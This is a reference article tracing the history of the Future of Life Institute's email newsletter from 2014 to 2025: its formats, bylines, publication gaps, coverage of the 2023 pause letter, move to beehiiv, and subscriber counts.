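# The Future of Life Institute newsletter, 2014 to 2025: format, editors and archive

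## The first issues, 2014 to 2016

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American nonprofit that works on extreme risks from artificial intelligence and other technologies. It has emailed a newsletter to subscribers since at least November 2014, at first every few months and later about once a month. Copies of old issues are on FLI's website, and they are nearly the only source for the early years. Each copy has a date and an author's name, but the email may have gone out on a different day, and others may have worked on the issue besides the credited author.

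FLI started in the Boston area in May 2014. Its founders were Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; Meia Chita-Tegmark; Anthony Aguirre; Victoria Krakovna; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, England. People in this circle use "existential risk" to mean a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. CSER's launch announcement, *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014), quoted a mission statement about "safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions of the future". Volunteers ran everything at first, and they concentrated more on outreach, leaving most of the research to older groups.

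### The earliest issue

The oldest issue in the Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Archives* is Jesse Galef's *November 2014 Newsletter* (2014), which appeared about two months before FLI held its first conference and announced a $10 million donation in January 2015. The issue is dated 27 November, but a second web copy with the same text is dated 26 November. The last page of the archive list has 13 entries, where a full page has 20, so no further page follows it.

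The archive doesn't settle whether FLI emailed anything before the November issue. That issue has no number, greeting or announcement that the newsletter is new. It opens with the winners of an essay contest that FLI had run with the Foundational Questions Institute, which funds physics research. People launching a newsletter usually mention the fact, so the omission is weak evidence of an earlier email, sent in the summer or autumn of 2014, that never reached the website. But the newsletter was written by volunteers in bullet points, and they may simply not have bothered with an introduction.

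Most of the November issue covered work by people outside FLI. Galef linked to pieces in the Financial Times, the New York Times and Computer World, and to a reply by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in an online debate about "The Myth of AI". FLI listed only one event of its own, a talk at Harvard by Martin Rees, a member of its advisory board. The most informative entry came from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, whose staff had attended a biosecurity meeting in London. They reported that about 12 American projects had stopped after the White House's moratorium on gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous), and that one major group studying H5N1 bird flu still had not vaccinated its researchers against it. The email itself included the substance of this news, while most of the other bullets were a sentence and a link.

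### January 2015, block by block

Galef's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) has the same format as the November issue: bullet points under three headings, "In the News", "Projects and Events" and "Other Updates", with a row of dashes between sections. FLI had a great deal to report this time.

"In the News" has two main bullets. In the first, Galef reported that leading AI researchers from industry and academia had signed an open letter, organised by FLI, calling for research to make AI more robust and beneficial. An indented list of fifteen outlets that had covered the letter, from WIRED and the BBC to Industry Week, takes up more room than the account of what the letter argued. Subscribers had to click through to the website to read the argument itself and the research priorities that went with it. The second main bullet covers Elon Musk's $10 million donation to FLI for a global research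 programme on keeping AI beneficial, with an indented list of six outlets that had reported it.

The conference appeared only in the second block, where Galef described it as FLI's first. "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" was held in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January and brought together AI researchers, industry leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics to find research directions that could bring out the benefits of AI and avoid the pitfalls. In the block's other bullet, FLI told researchers that applications for the new grants would open on Thursday 22 January, and that people in economics, law, ethics and policy could apply as well as computer scientists. Under "Other Updates", FLI welcomed the computer scientist Francesca Rossi to its scientific advisory board and repeated, word for word, its November request to follow it on Facebook and Twitter.

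Because the January issue sorted its news into bullets, a subscriber could have read the whole issue without learning that the letter, the donation and the conference were connected. Ariel Conn's year-end article, *2015: An Amazing Year in Review* (2015), made the connection by telling the events in order. About 80 people came to the conference in Puerto Rico, nearly all of them had signed the letter by the end, and Musk announced his donation as the conference closed. Conn also wrote that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety beforehand. The sequence of events is much easier to believe than this claim, which deserves some caution because it is FLI's judgement of its own event in a piece meant to celebrate the year.

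In the January list of outlets, a stray comma splits ZDNet, a technology news site, into "Z" and "DNet". Conn's review eleven months later contains the same list with the same error, which suggests that FLI reused some of its earlier text.

### Following the grants

The January issue announced a deadline, and later issues reported what followed. In his *April 2015 Newsletter* (2015), Galef reported nearly 300 applications. Experts had reviewed them, and FLI had invited roughly a quarter of the applicants, or about 75, to send full proposals by 17 May. It hoped to name the winners by 1 July.

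It kept to that date, according to Conn's review. The *Future of Life Institute Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reported that FLI planned to give $7 million in total to 37 research teams. These were about half of the teams invited to the second stage and about one in eight of those that had applied. The newsletter also named a second funder beside Musk, the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organisation. Open Philanthropy said it contributed $1,186,000 so that FLI could fund more of the good proposals.

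More than a year later, FLI wrote in the *FLI September, 2016 Newsletter* (2016) that the 37 recipients had received over $2 million by the autumn of 2015, presumably a first instalment, and had since produced 45 scientific publications. A subscriber who kept every issue could therefore trace the money from a donor's gift to a list of papers over about twenty months, which few newsletters from small nonprofits make possible. However, all the figures on results are FLI's own, and a count of publications does not measure whether the research made AI safer.

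The newsletter gave readers little idea of the research until its longer format of 2016. The September issue that year has a piece on David Parkes, who was working on incentives that would lead AI systems to act in ways good for society as well as for themselves. The *FLI November, 2016 Newsletter* (2016) leads with two other grant recipients, Heather Roff and Peter Asaro. Roff was trying to define autonomous weapons, and Asaro was asking who is liable when one goes wrong.

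### From Galef to Conn

Galef's name is on the first three issues (November 2014, January 2015 and April 2015), but his position is harder to establish. The Future of Life Institute's *Author: Jesse Galef* page lists the newsletters and a handful of posts, including two from 11 January 2015 on the conference and the open letter. The last item dates from June 2015. The page has no biography or job title. A photo caption in Conn's review names him among the founders and their friends, also without a role. It seems fair to say that he compiled the newsletter, but calling him its editor would be a guess.

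The format had started to loosen by the time he left. The April issue has no "Other Updates" block. The summer issue, whose author field contains only "admin", kept the bullets but put them under "Top Developments", "Events" and "Other Updates". Most of the bullets now begin with a short, headline-like label, such as "Open letter about autonomous weapons".

Headlines first appeared in Conn's *FLI November Newsletter* (2015). It has two short articles in ordinary paragraphs, each with its own heading. One introduces a redesigned news site on existential risk. The other explains why FLI had begun to support research into who finances nuclear weapons. FLI argued that some investment in them serves profit more than national security and may make accidental war more likely. Bullets now appear only at the end, in a list of seven items headed "In case you missed it", which runs from a talk at the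 United Nations to a science-fiction story by the physicist Frank Wilczek.

Conn had worked in advertising, marketing and scientific research, and the Future of Life Institute's biography *Ariel Conn* states that she oversaw media and outreach from 2015 to 2019. The obvious explanation for the new style is that a professional had replaced a volunteer, but the website probably mattered as much. FLI had opened its first news site in the spring of 2015. According to the announcement *Future of Life Institute existential risk news site*, it would carry articles by journalists and a blog by researchers and volunteers. In October FLI relaunched its whole website around news of AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change. From then on, the newsletter could send readers to FLI's own articles instead of to the Financial Times, as it had once done.

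Conn's year-end review, dated 31 December 2015, departed furthest from the earlier bulleted format. It is a long illustrated narrative with section headings such as "In the beginning" and "Forging ahead". It covers the conference, the letters, the grants and the relaunch, then lists dozens of talks and interviews. Parts of it are almost unchanged from earlier issues, including Galef's April account of a meeting on biotechnology risks.

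Conn's byline then disappears. The titled issues of 2016 all list "admin" as the author, so her name is on only two issues from these years. Given her job, she very likely went on running the newsletter, and the 2016 issues are full of her articles and podcast interviews. She is probably also the unnamed writer who describes, in the first person, talking with two scientists about nuclear winter in the *FLI October, 2016 Newsletter* (2016).

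### The issues of 2016

The *FLI March, 2016 Newsletter* (2016) covers January and February under nine headings, including AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind; the gene-editing technique CRISPR; and a starter reading list on AI safety that Krakovna compiled. It also announces a conference on nuclear weapons on 2 April. The *FLI Spring Newsletter 2016* (2016) reports that, at the conference, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, announced that the city would divest its $1 billion pension fund from companies that make nuclear weapons. FLI had pressed the city council to do this. Three of the spring issue's five headings concern nuclear weapons, so the early newsletter was not only about AI.

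By the summer FLI had settled on a template. The *FLI July, 2016 Newsletter* (2016) opens with several paragraphs of a feature and a link to the rest. The feature is about a congressional committee's subpoenas to groups that had investigated ExxonMobil. A podcast follows on whether an earthquake could set off a global catastrophe. FLI offered it as a trial and asked listeners whether it should become a series. The next section, "ICYMI: This Month's Most Popular Articles", gives an excerpt from each piece and usually names its author. The issue ends with a note that the opinion pieces do not necessarily represent FLI's views, and an appeal for volunteer writers.

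The *FLI August, 2016 Newsletter* (2016) added a block called "What We've Been Up To This Month", which covered the talks, papers and conferences of FLI's own people. The block was absent in September but returned in October and November. News about FLI's people had filled much of the email in early 2015. By late 2016 it sat in the middle, below a lead feature and a podcast, and the newsletter had become largely a guide to FLI's website.

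### How often it came out

Readers can put the issues in order using the Future of Life Institute's *Category: Newsletters* page, which omits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute newsletters that are mixed in with FLI's own in its main archive. Three entries on the page have no title. One, dated 16 August 2015, is the summer issue, and the dates of the other two fit the missing June and December 2016 issues.

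| Issue | Date on web copy | Byline | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | 26 and 27 November 2014 | Jesse Galef | Bullets in three blocks |
| January 2015 | 31 January and 1 February 2015 | Jesse Galef | Bullets in three blocks |
| April 2015 | 1 and 2 April 2015 | Jesse Galef | Bullets in two blocks |
| Summer 2015 | 16 August 2015 | admin | Labelled bullets |
| November 2015 | 18 November 2015 | Ariel Conn | Headed articles, one list |
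| 2015 review | 31 December 2015 | Ariel Conn | Long narrative |
| March 2016 | 14 March 2016 | admin | Headed articles |
| Spring 2016 | 31 May 2016 | admin | Headed articles |
| Untitled, probably June 2016 | 9 July 2016 | — | — |
| July 2016 | 14 October 2016 | admin | Feature, podcast, popular articles |
| August 2016 | 14 October 2016 | admin | The same, with FLI's activities |
| September 2016 | 14 October 2016 | admin | Feature, podcasts, popular articles |
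| October 2016 | 27 November 2016 | admin | The same, with FLI's activities |
| November 2016 | 2 December 2016 | admin | The same, with FLI's activities |
| Untitled, probably December 2016 | 17 January 2017 | — | — |

The dates show roughly how often issues appeared, but they don't establish the day any issue was sent. The copy of the April 2015 issue dated 1 April describes a meeting on 4 April as already over, and three issues from 2016 share a single date in October. FLI sent five issues in 2015, counting the year-end review, with more than four months between the spring and summer ones. It seems to have sent them when it had enough to report. As the newsletter became more regular, month names replaced "Spring" and "Summer" in the titles after May 2016. From July 2016 there is an issue for every month, if the untitled entry dated 17 January is the December issue. The *FLI January, 2017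 Newsletter* (2017) followed on 2 February.

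## The monthly digest, 2017 to 2022

By the start of 2017 FLI was sending an issue almost every month. The untitled web copy of 17 January 2017 is a review of the year, not the missing December issue. FLI's *Our content* page for "admin" gives its title as "FLI 2016 in Review: AI Safety Research to Nuclear Weapons". The newsletter's steadiest stretch was from November 2017 to June 2020, when an issue appeared in each of 32 consecutive months. FLI's *Our content* list of newsletters has the issues from February 2018 to September 2019, and other web copies cover the remaining months.

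Revathi Kumar compiled the newsletter for most of this period, to judge by the bylines. *FLI August, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) is the earliest issue firmly attributed to Kumar. It leads with an open letter in which the heads of about 100 robotics and AI companies asked the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons. Kumar may well have started in January. The "admin" page has no newsletters between the review of 2016 and the October 2022 issue, so FLI presumably published the early 2017 issues under someone's name, and Conn is the only other obvious candidate. Kumar's last byline is on the June 2020 issue. The Future of Life Institute's *Our content* page for Kumar has no job title or biography, so Kumar's exact role, like Galef's, is hard to establish.

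### The issue of January 2018

Kumar's *FLI January, 2018 Newsletter* (2018) is a typical monthly issue. It leads with the podcast, a conversation between Conn, FLI's Richard Mallah and Chelsea Finn of the University of California, Berkeley. Two short paragraphs under the heading "Top AI Breakthroughs and Challenges of 2017" introduce the guests and name the topics they discussed, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero and the role of AI in fake news, but do not describe the guests' views.

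The next item is a notice that FLI had extended the deadline for initial applications to its 2018 AI safety grants by a week, to 25 February. Kumar could keep it to three sentences because the *FLI December, 2017 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2018) had opened with the competition and explained what kind of research FLI wanted to fund.

The longest block, "ICYMI: This Month's Most Popular Articles", has excerpts from five pieces. In one, Stuart Russell and three members of FLI replied to Paul Scharre, a military expert who had argued that people shouldn't fear "slaughterbots", the swarms of tiny killer drones in *Slaughterbots*, a short film that FLI helped make in 2017. Another piece belongs to a series on the Asilomar Principles, 23 guidelines for AI that came out of an FLI conference that year. This block has the most substance in the issue, but the excerpts are brief, and the one from the reply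 to Scharre doesn't explain why FLI disagreed with him.

"What We've Been Up to This Month" lists what four people at FLI had done. Tegmark gave a talk on AI safety at the American Museum of Natural History, and Conn sat on a panel at a side event in Davos. Krakovna went to a retreat on AI strategy, and Lucas Perry spoke in Cambridge about divesting from companies that make nuclear weapons. All of this was over by the time the email went out, so the list was presumably meant to show supporters and colleagues that FLI was busy.

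"FLI in the News" quotes four outside pieces, mostly the passages that mention FLI. Unlike the 2014 news block, this section is about FLI itself. One piece is about Peter Asaro, a finalist for a technology award, who had received a $116,000 grant from FLI in 2015. The issue ends with one sentence on jobs, research positions and volunteering, with a link to FLI's "Get Involved" page.

The blocks could run longer when there was more to report. Kumar's *FLI November, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), which leads with the release of *Slaughterbots*, quotes nine press articles and includes news from partner organisations and five long job adverts, four of them for the Future of Humanity Institute. The December 2017 issue profiles two "Volunteers of the Year". One led a team that had translated FLI's research priorities into Japanese, and the other helped recruit Russian translators, so FLI still relied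 on volunteers for some of its work.

### More room for the podcast

In January 2018 the podcast, which FLI had first offered as a trial, took up about a tenth of the newsletter's text. Its share grew as FLI added series and the other sections shrank. Kumar's *FLI March, 2019 Newsletter* (2019) has only one article in its press section, from Forbes. It leads with four items on autonomous weapons: a video, an editorial in the medical journal BMJ, an open letter from health professionals and a podcast episode. FLI rarely invited replies, but here it asked listeners to comment on which argument for a ban they found most compelling.

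Kumar's *FLI December, 2019 Newsletter* (2020) opens with a podcast conversation between Tegmark and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Two of the four "December Highlights" are also podcast episodes. Three of the eight highlights of the year are podcast series: FLI's original podcast, an AI alignment series hosted by Perry, and a climate series for which Conn had interviewed more than 30 experts.

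Kumar's *FLI April, 2020 Newsletter* (2020) devotes about two-fifths of its text to podcasts, roughly four times their share in January 2018, and no longer has blocks for popular articles and staff activities. It leads with experts' views on what COVID-19 could teach people about other catastrophes, followed by two podcast episodes, each with a description of more than 100 words, and the announcement of a short-story contest with a first prize of $1,000. If anything, the podcast was less prominent than usual in April. Kumar's *FLI January, 2020 Newsletter* (2020) and *FLI May, 2020 Newsletter* (2020) both open with an episode and have "New Podcast" in their headings.

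FLI probably had more audio to promote and fewer articles. Conn, who had written many of the pieces that the newsletter excerpted, left her post in 2019. Tegmark wrote in the *FLI January 2021 Newsletter* that the podcast had grown by 23% in 2020, with about 300,000 listens.

### Handovers and gaps

After Kumar the byline changed often.

| Issues | Byline | Dates on web copies |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 or earlier, to June 2020 | Revathi Kumar | to 15 July 2020 |
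| August and September 2020 | Anna Yelizarova | 5 August and 5 September 2020 |
| January to June 2021 | Georgiana Gilgallon | 25 January to 2 July 2021 |
| Summer 2021 | Eryk | 28 September 2021 |
| October and November 2021 | Georgiana Gilgallon | 10 December 2021 |
| December 2021 to August 2022 | Will Jones | 21 December 2021 to 14 September 2022 |
| September 2022 | — | 17 October 2022 |
| October and November 2022 | admin | 11 November and 9 December 2022 |

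The Future of Life Institute's *Our content* list for these years has no issue for July 2020. Yelizarova's *FLI August, 2020 Newsletter* (2020) covers autonomous weapons, nuclear testing and AI ethics, while Yelizarova's *FLI September, 2020 Newsletter* (2020) consists almost entirely of three podcast episodes. It isn't certain that Yelizarova wrote either issue. The Future of Life Institute's *Our content* page for Yelizarova also has her name on the website's entries for FLI's five founders, all from the same August, so she may have been the person who posted material to the site.

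No issue survives for October, November or December 2020. The web copies on either side of the gap are dated 5 September 2020 and 25 January 2021, but the actual gap was probably about a month shorter. The September issue opens by inviting readers to listen to a podcast episode on climate intervention. The Future of Life Institute's *Our content* list of podcasts gives that episode's release date as 30 September, so the issue is unlikely to have gone out on the 5th.

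FLI was active during the gap. It released one podcast episode in October, one in November and two in December, and on 9 December it gave its Future of Life Award to William Foege and, posthumously, Viktor Zhdanov for their part in eradicating smallpox. The January issue covers the award and includes two podcast items, both from December, one of which is about the award. It omits the October and November episodes. An editor catching up after four months would probably have included them, so FLI may have sent an email in the autumn that was never posted on the website. But perhaps the editor just chose the most recent items.

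The Future of Life Institute's *Our content* page for Gilgallon lists newsletters from January to November 2021, and by December Gilgallon was FLI's Director of Communications. The exception is *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter* (2021), whose author field gives only the first name Eryk. It replaced the July and August issues, and September had no separate issue either. The web copy is dated 28 September but includes a job advert with a 20 September deadline, so subscribers had very likely received the email by that deadline.

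### Policy moves above the podcast

The January 2021 issue also changed the order of sections. A letter from Tegmark is followed by "Policy & Advocacy Efforts", "New Podcast Episodes" and "News & Opportunities". The newsletter kept this template for the year, with small changes to the section names. For example, the policy section of Gilgallon's *FLI February 2021 Newsletter* (2021) includes FLI's discussions with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American agency that was developing guidance on AI risk.

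The newsletter had more policy work to report because FLI was hiring people to do it. Gilgallon's *FLI March 2021 Newsletter* (2021) opens by advertising three policy jobs, including Director of European Policy. In Gilgallon's *FLI October 2021 Newsletter* (2021), Mark Brakel is representing FLI at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons, and two months later the newsletter calls him Director of European Policy. The October issue also includes FLI's recommendations that the European Union's draft AI Act ban all manipulation by AI and class large language models as high-risk.

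The last block brought back links to outside journalism that wasn't about FLI, which had largely disappeared from the newsletter. Gilgallon's March issue recommends articles on deforestation and disease and on Britain's nuclear stockpile. The newsletter was still mainly a digest of FLI's own output.

As in 2015, readers could follow a grants programme from one issue to the next. Gilgallon's *FLI June 2021 Newsletter* (2021) announced that the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and the Shiba Inu coin community had given $25 million for work on existential risk. In the summer issue, FLI said it would launch the programme within weeks, and in October it opened fellowships for PhD students and postdoctoral researchers. Gilgallon's *FLI November 2021 Newsletter* (2021) reported almost 100 applications from people in 18 countries.

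### Special issues

FLI also sent emails on a single subject between the monthly issues. Gilgallon's *Special FLI Newsletter* (2021), dated 26 January, marked the start of the United Nations treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Gilgallon's *Special Newsletter* (2021), dated 28 September, announced an award to three people who had helped to save the ozone layer.

The special issue of 13 December 2021 is the first with Will Jones's byline and has none of the regular blocks. Jones's *Special Newsletter* (2021) announced *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, a sequel to the 2017 film. FLI answered critics who had called the first film unrealistic by arguing that armies had since used such weapons in battle. It backed the International Committee of the Red Cross's call for a treaty against autonomous weapons that target people. Readers could watch the film and sign an Amnesty International petition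 before governments met in Geneva to discuss the proposal. The upcoming meeting gave FLI a good reason not to hold the film for the monthly digest.

The special issue probably went out by email earlier than its web copy suggests. Jones wrote in it that FLI had released the film "today", and Jones's *FLI December 2021 Newsletter* (2021), dated 21 December, places the release at the beginning of the month. The December issue also leads with the film, reuses much of the text and adds FLI's figure of more than 10 million viewers.

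Jones's December issue also repeats several paragraphs nearly word for word from the November issue, which has Gilgallon's name on it. They include paragraphs on a robot dog with a rifle and an attempted assassination by drone in Iraq. Either Jones reused a colleague's work or Jones wrote the originals, which is another reason not to treat a byline as proof of authorship.

### Jobs, contests and headlines in 2022

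The Future of Life Institute's *Our content* page for Jones lists every monthly issue from December 2021 to August 2022. It also lists an untitled newsletter of 8 February 2022, which may be another special issue, since the regular February issue followed ten days later.

Jones's *FLI February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) begins with five job openings, each with a description and a link: an EU policy analyst, a podcast host, an editorial manager, a human resources manager and an operations specialist. In January 2018, Kumar had covered job openings in one sentence at the bottom of the newsletter. The only item in the policy block is a newspaper column in which FLI's Risto Uuk called for stronger protection against manipulation in the AI Act. In one of the two podcast episodes, Aguirre and Yelizarova explained and promoted FLI's worldbuilding contest, which asked entrants to imagine plausible and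 hopeful futures. The other was an interview with the philosopher David Chalmers, and below it Jones announced that Perry, the podcast's host, was leaving.

Three months later FLI was still advertising for a host, and Jones's *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (2022) has no podcast block. Its lead item, "France backs major FLI position", reports that France, which held the EU presidency, had proposed that the AI Act should cover general-purpose AI systems, meaning large models that can do many different tasks. FLI had argued for this since the Act's first draft and had recently held a workshop for parliamentary assistants. Some influence is therefore plausible, but Jones gave no evidence that FLI had changed French officials' minds. The newsletter then presents the contest's twenty finalists, with an invitation to send them feedback, and advertises for a social media manager to help revamp FLI's communications.

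Until September 2022, the title of each monthly web copy gave only the month and year, although the email itself often had a headline at the top. FLI then began to put the main story in the title. Its *Our content* list gives the September issue as "FLI September 2022 Newsletter: $3M Impacts of Nuclear War Grants Program!" The October title adds "Against Reckless Nuclear Escalation", and the November one "AI Liability Directive". Jones's name isn't on any of these three issues. The monthly schedule then broke again, with no issue listed for December 2022 or January 2023.

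## The redesign of 2023 and the move to beehiiv

After the two-month gap, FLI resumed the newsletter in February 2023 with the short, regular blocks it had introduced the previous autumn. Most of them lasted into 2024. In Akhil's *FLI September 2022 Newsletter* (2022), FLI told long-time subscribers that it had redesigned the newsletter and asked for their opinion. That issue already had every regular block of the February issue.

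### A five-minute read

The last issue in the old style, Jones's *FLI August 2022 Newsletter* (2022), has long items under the headings "Grants", "Policy" and "Media". Jones spent three paragraphs on synthetic media, covering the new trade of "prompt engineering", a fake video of President Zelensky and a warning from the Vatican about nuclear weapons. Subscribers couldn't see in advance what the issue contained or how long it would take to read. The web copy also has leftover template text, such as "d your own text".

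The February 2023 issue, "Progress on Autonomous Weapons!" (Future of Life Institute, 2023), opens with the number of subscribers (24,000+), a request to recommend the newsletter to friends, a reading time of five minutes and a list of four topics. The lead story is about a conference in Costa Rica at which 33 Latin American and Caribbean states promoted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. FLI presented it as a way around the UN forum in Geneva, where a few states can veto progress.

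"Governance and Policy Updates" has one sentence each on AI, nuclear security and biotechnology. "Updates from FLI" has three items: a panel in The Hague, a television discussion between Tegmark and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, and a podcast interview with Neel Nanda, who studies how neural networks work internally. Podcasts once filled much of the newsletter, but here they have a single bullet.

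The longest block, "New Research", was about a survey by CSER, which found that people in the United States and Britain knew too little about nuclear winter. FLI described the survey in one sentence, without numbers. Under "Why this matters" it argued that the risk of nuclear war was the highest since 1962, and under "Dive deeper" it pointed readers to its own award for the scientists who discovered nuclear winter. Two FLI videos on the subject followed. The labels made it easy to tell the finding from FLI's opinion of it, but readers learned more about FLI's work than about the survey.

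"What We're Reading" continued the outside recommendations that Gilgallon had brought back in 2021. One item warned that keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons may not be enough, because people tend to defer to automated systems.

"Hindsight is 20/20" was usually a short history lesson, often about someone who had received FLI's Future of Life Award. Vasily Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who refused to approve a nuclear launch in 1962, appears in the *FLI October 2022 Newsletter* (2022) and again a year later. Matthew Meselson, who campaigned against biological weapons, appears in the *FLI November 2022 Newsletter* (2022) and again the following April. In February 2023, a month before it published the pause letter, FLI used the section for its own Asilomar Principles, which ask teams developing AI not to race each other at the expense of safety.

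The issue ends with "Chart of the Month", a graph from Our World in Data on the history of innovation.

### The same issue a year later

The February 2024 issue, *FLI x The Elders, and #BanDeepfakes*, has most of the same blocks, but some contain much more.

| | February 2023 | February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reading time | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Stories above the regular blocks | One | Four |
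| Governance and Policy Updates | One item each on AI, nuclear security and biotechnology | Five items, all on AI |
| Updates from FLI | Three items | Ten items |
| Podcast | In "Updates from FLI" | In "Updates from FLI" |
| Grants | None | A story of their own near the top |
| New Research | Survey on nuclear winter | Report on computing power and AI governance |
| What We're Reading | Four items | Three items |
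| Hindsight is 20/20 | Asilomar Principles | Absent |
| Chart of the Month | History of innovation | Absent |

The last chart appeared in the May 2023 issue, Jones's *Progress on the EU AI Act!* (2023). "Hindsight" lasted until at least October, when it featured Arkhipov for the second time, in the Future of Life Institute's *Everyone's (Finally) Talking About AI Safety*. FLI didn't explain either change. By then it had more news of its own to fit in, and both blocks were easy to cut because they rarely contained news.

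The newsletter gave more of its space to AI and less to other subjects, though it still covered them. One of the four top stories in February 2024 is an open letter that FLI wrote with The Elders, a group of former world leaders founded by Nelson Mandela. The letter covers the climate crisis, nuclear weapons and pandemics as well as AI. The other three stories are about a campaign against deepfakes, new grants and a forthcoming newsletter on autonomous weapons.

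Where grants appeared in the newsletter depended on whether FLI had money to offer. The September 2022 issue leads with at least $3 million in grants for research on the effects of nuclear war. In October and November, FLI listed its grants and fellowships under "In Case You Missed It", along with the podcast, which had just returned with a new series of interviews. The February 2023 issue has no grants item. In October 2023, fellowships for PhD students and postdoctoral researchers had their own block. The February 2024 grants also had their own block, which offered $15,000 per proposal for work on AI and development goals or on institutions to govern advanced AI.

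FLI reported in the June 2023 issue, *Our Most Realistic Nuclear War Simulation Yet*, that it had awarded more than $4 million for the nuclear research. In the next issue, it put the number of projects at ten.

### How it covered the pause letter

FLI released the pause letter on 22 March 2023, asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's new model, for at least six months. The March issue, Akhil's *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (2023), came out nine days later, judging by its web copy. Much of it is about the letter.

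In the lead story, Akhil asked readers to sign the letter calling for a pause, arguing that labs were trying to build artificial general intelligence while cutting their ethics and safety staff, and that society needed time to adapt. The "New Research" block summarised GPT-4's system card, in which OpenAI described the model's risks and its efforts to reduce them. Akhil recommended reading the card in full, but used it to argue that no single company could deal with all of these risks. The block then covered the rules that the letter proposed putting in place before labs trained larger models, including a new regulator and legal liability for harm.

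One bullet, under "Updates from FLI", covers the letter's reception. Akhil reported that the Financial Times, Wired, the New York Times and "a dozen others" had covered it extensively, but did not say what any of them thought of it. "Hindsight is 20/20" comes closest to an objection. It recalls the physicists who urged the United States in 1945 not to use the atomic bomb on Japan. Akhil asked how likely it was that labs under commercial and geopolitical pressure would pause, and whether anyone could reverse what had already begun. These questions raise a serious doubt about whether the letter could work, but Akhil did not answer them.

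Jones's *Don't Look Up!* (2023), the April issue, gives the reception more room. Under the heading "Open Letter Impact!", Jones reported that:

- twelve members of the European Parliament, spurred on by the letter, had called for tailored rules for large AI models and a global summit;
- the leaders of three international standards bodies had cited it;
- a US Senate subcommittee had discussed it at a hearing on AI in defence;
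- it had led to "intense media coverage and debate" in seven publications and broadcasters.

Jones did not list a pause among the European lawmakers' demands, so even the best of this news was more about the letter's influence than support for its main request. The word "debate" is the only sign that anyone disagreed, and Jones named no critics and gave none of their arguments. The same issue promoted an article in which Tegmark compared the world's reaction to AI with *Don't Look Up*, a satirical film about people who fail to deal with an approaching asteroid.

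Neither issue included any outside criticism. That isn't surprising for a campaign group still collecting signatures, but a subscriber with no other source would have had an unbalanced view.

FLI was more open about opposition in June, after Tegmark and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argued in a public debate that AI research poses an existential threat. The newsletter names their opponents, Mitchell and Yann LeCun of Meta, and reports that audience agreement with Tegmark's side fell from 67% to 64%. It also explains that the voting app failed and that the final figures came from an email poll. Readers still had to go to the recording to learn what Mitchell and LeCun had argued.

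FLI returned to its pause letter in the September 2023 newsletter, which led with *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, and again in the March 2024 issue, titled "A pause didn't happen. So what did?" In the March issue, FLI admitted that labs had not paused, but pointed to "an unbelievable amount of progress and momentum" on AI risk since the letter.

### From Akhil to Munro

The bylines changed almost as often in these months as they had in 2021. On the web copies, Akhil (no surname given) is credited with the September 2022 and March 2023 issues, "Support" with those of February and June 2023, and Will Jones with those of April and May 2023. "Support" is presumably a shared account for the website, as "admin" probably was.

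The format hardly changed from one byline to the next, and later issues reused some of the text. In the October 2022 issue, bylined "admin", FLI explained why general-purpose AI needs regulation and gave "GPT-3 or Stable Diffusion" as examples of models that people could misuse. Jones's May 2023 issue has the same explanation almost word for word, with GPT-3 updated to GPT-4, so whoever compiled an issue evidently worked from earlier ones.

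The frequent changes seem to have ended with Maggie Munro. The July 2023 issue is the first with her name, and her author page at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists the issues of 2026 up to November. Her role is also clearer than Galef's or Kumar's was. According to FLI's biography *Maggie Munro*, she is its Communications Strategist and manages its social media and monthly newsletter. She worked in American politics before joining FLI. "Manages" could cover anything from writing every item to collecting them from colleagues, but FLI does name her as the person in charge.

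### beehiiv, not Substack

Munro's first issue, *Hollywood Talks AI*, was also the first that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) sent from a new service. In a two-sentence note headed "New Newsletter Platform", FLI told subscribers that it had just switched and hoped the change would improve their reading experience. FLI didn't name either platform in the note.

The newsletter moved to beehiiv, a commercial service that sends newsletters and hosts their back issues on the web. The Future of Life Institute's *Archive* for this edition is marked "Powered by beehiiv" at the bottom. The oldest issue on its last page is *Hollywood Talks AI*, dated 1 August 2023 and credited to Munro. An "Older Editions" link leads to earlier issues, and FLI kept posting copies of new ones on its main website.

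The content changed less than the technology. *Hollywood Talks AI* leads with *Artificial Escalation*, FLI's short film about AI in the command of nuclear weapons, and then covers the strikes by Hollywood writers and actors. The regular blocks follow in their usual order, without the chart.

Some descriptions place the main newsletter on Substack, a competitor of beehiiv, apparently by mistake. The beehiiv archive begins with the issue that announced the switch, and there is no trace of a Substack edition of the main newsletter before or after that issue. FLI never named the service it used before July 2023, which could have been any of several.

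The confusion could have come from two other newsletters, both on Substack. One is FLI's separate newsletter on European AI law, which the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter 33* describes as a brief newsletter by FLI that comes out every two weeks. The other is unrelated to FLI but has almost the same name. Reletter's *The Future of Life*, an entry in a directory of newsletters, lists the newsletter's author as David Veksler and its subject as AI risks and the future of life in the universe. FLI doesn't include it among its own newsletters.

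### Counting subscribers

The redesigned issues state how many subscribers the newsletter had, always as a round number with a plus sign.

| Issue | Stated subscribers |
|---|---|
| September 2022 to February 2023 | 24,000+ |
| March 2023 | 25,000+ |
| April and May 2023 | 27,000+ |
| June 2023 | 28,000+ |
| July 2023 | 29,000+ |
| September 2023 | 40,000+ |
| October 2023 | 41,000+ |
| February 2024 | 42,000+ |
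| March 2025 | 44,000+ |

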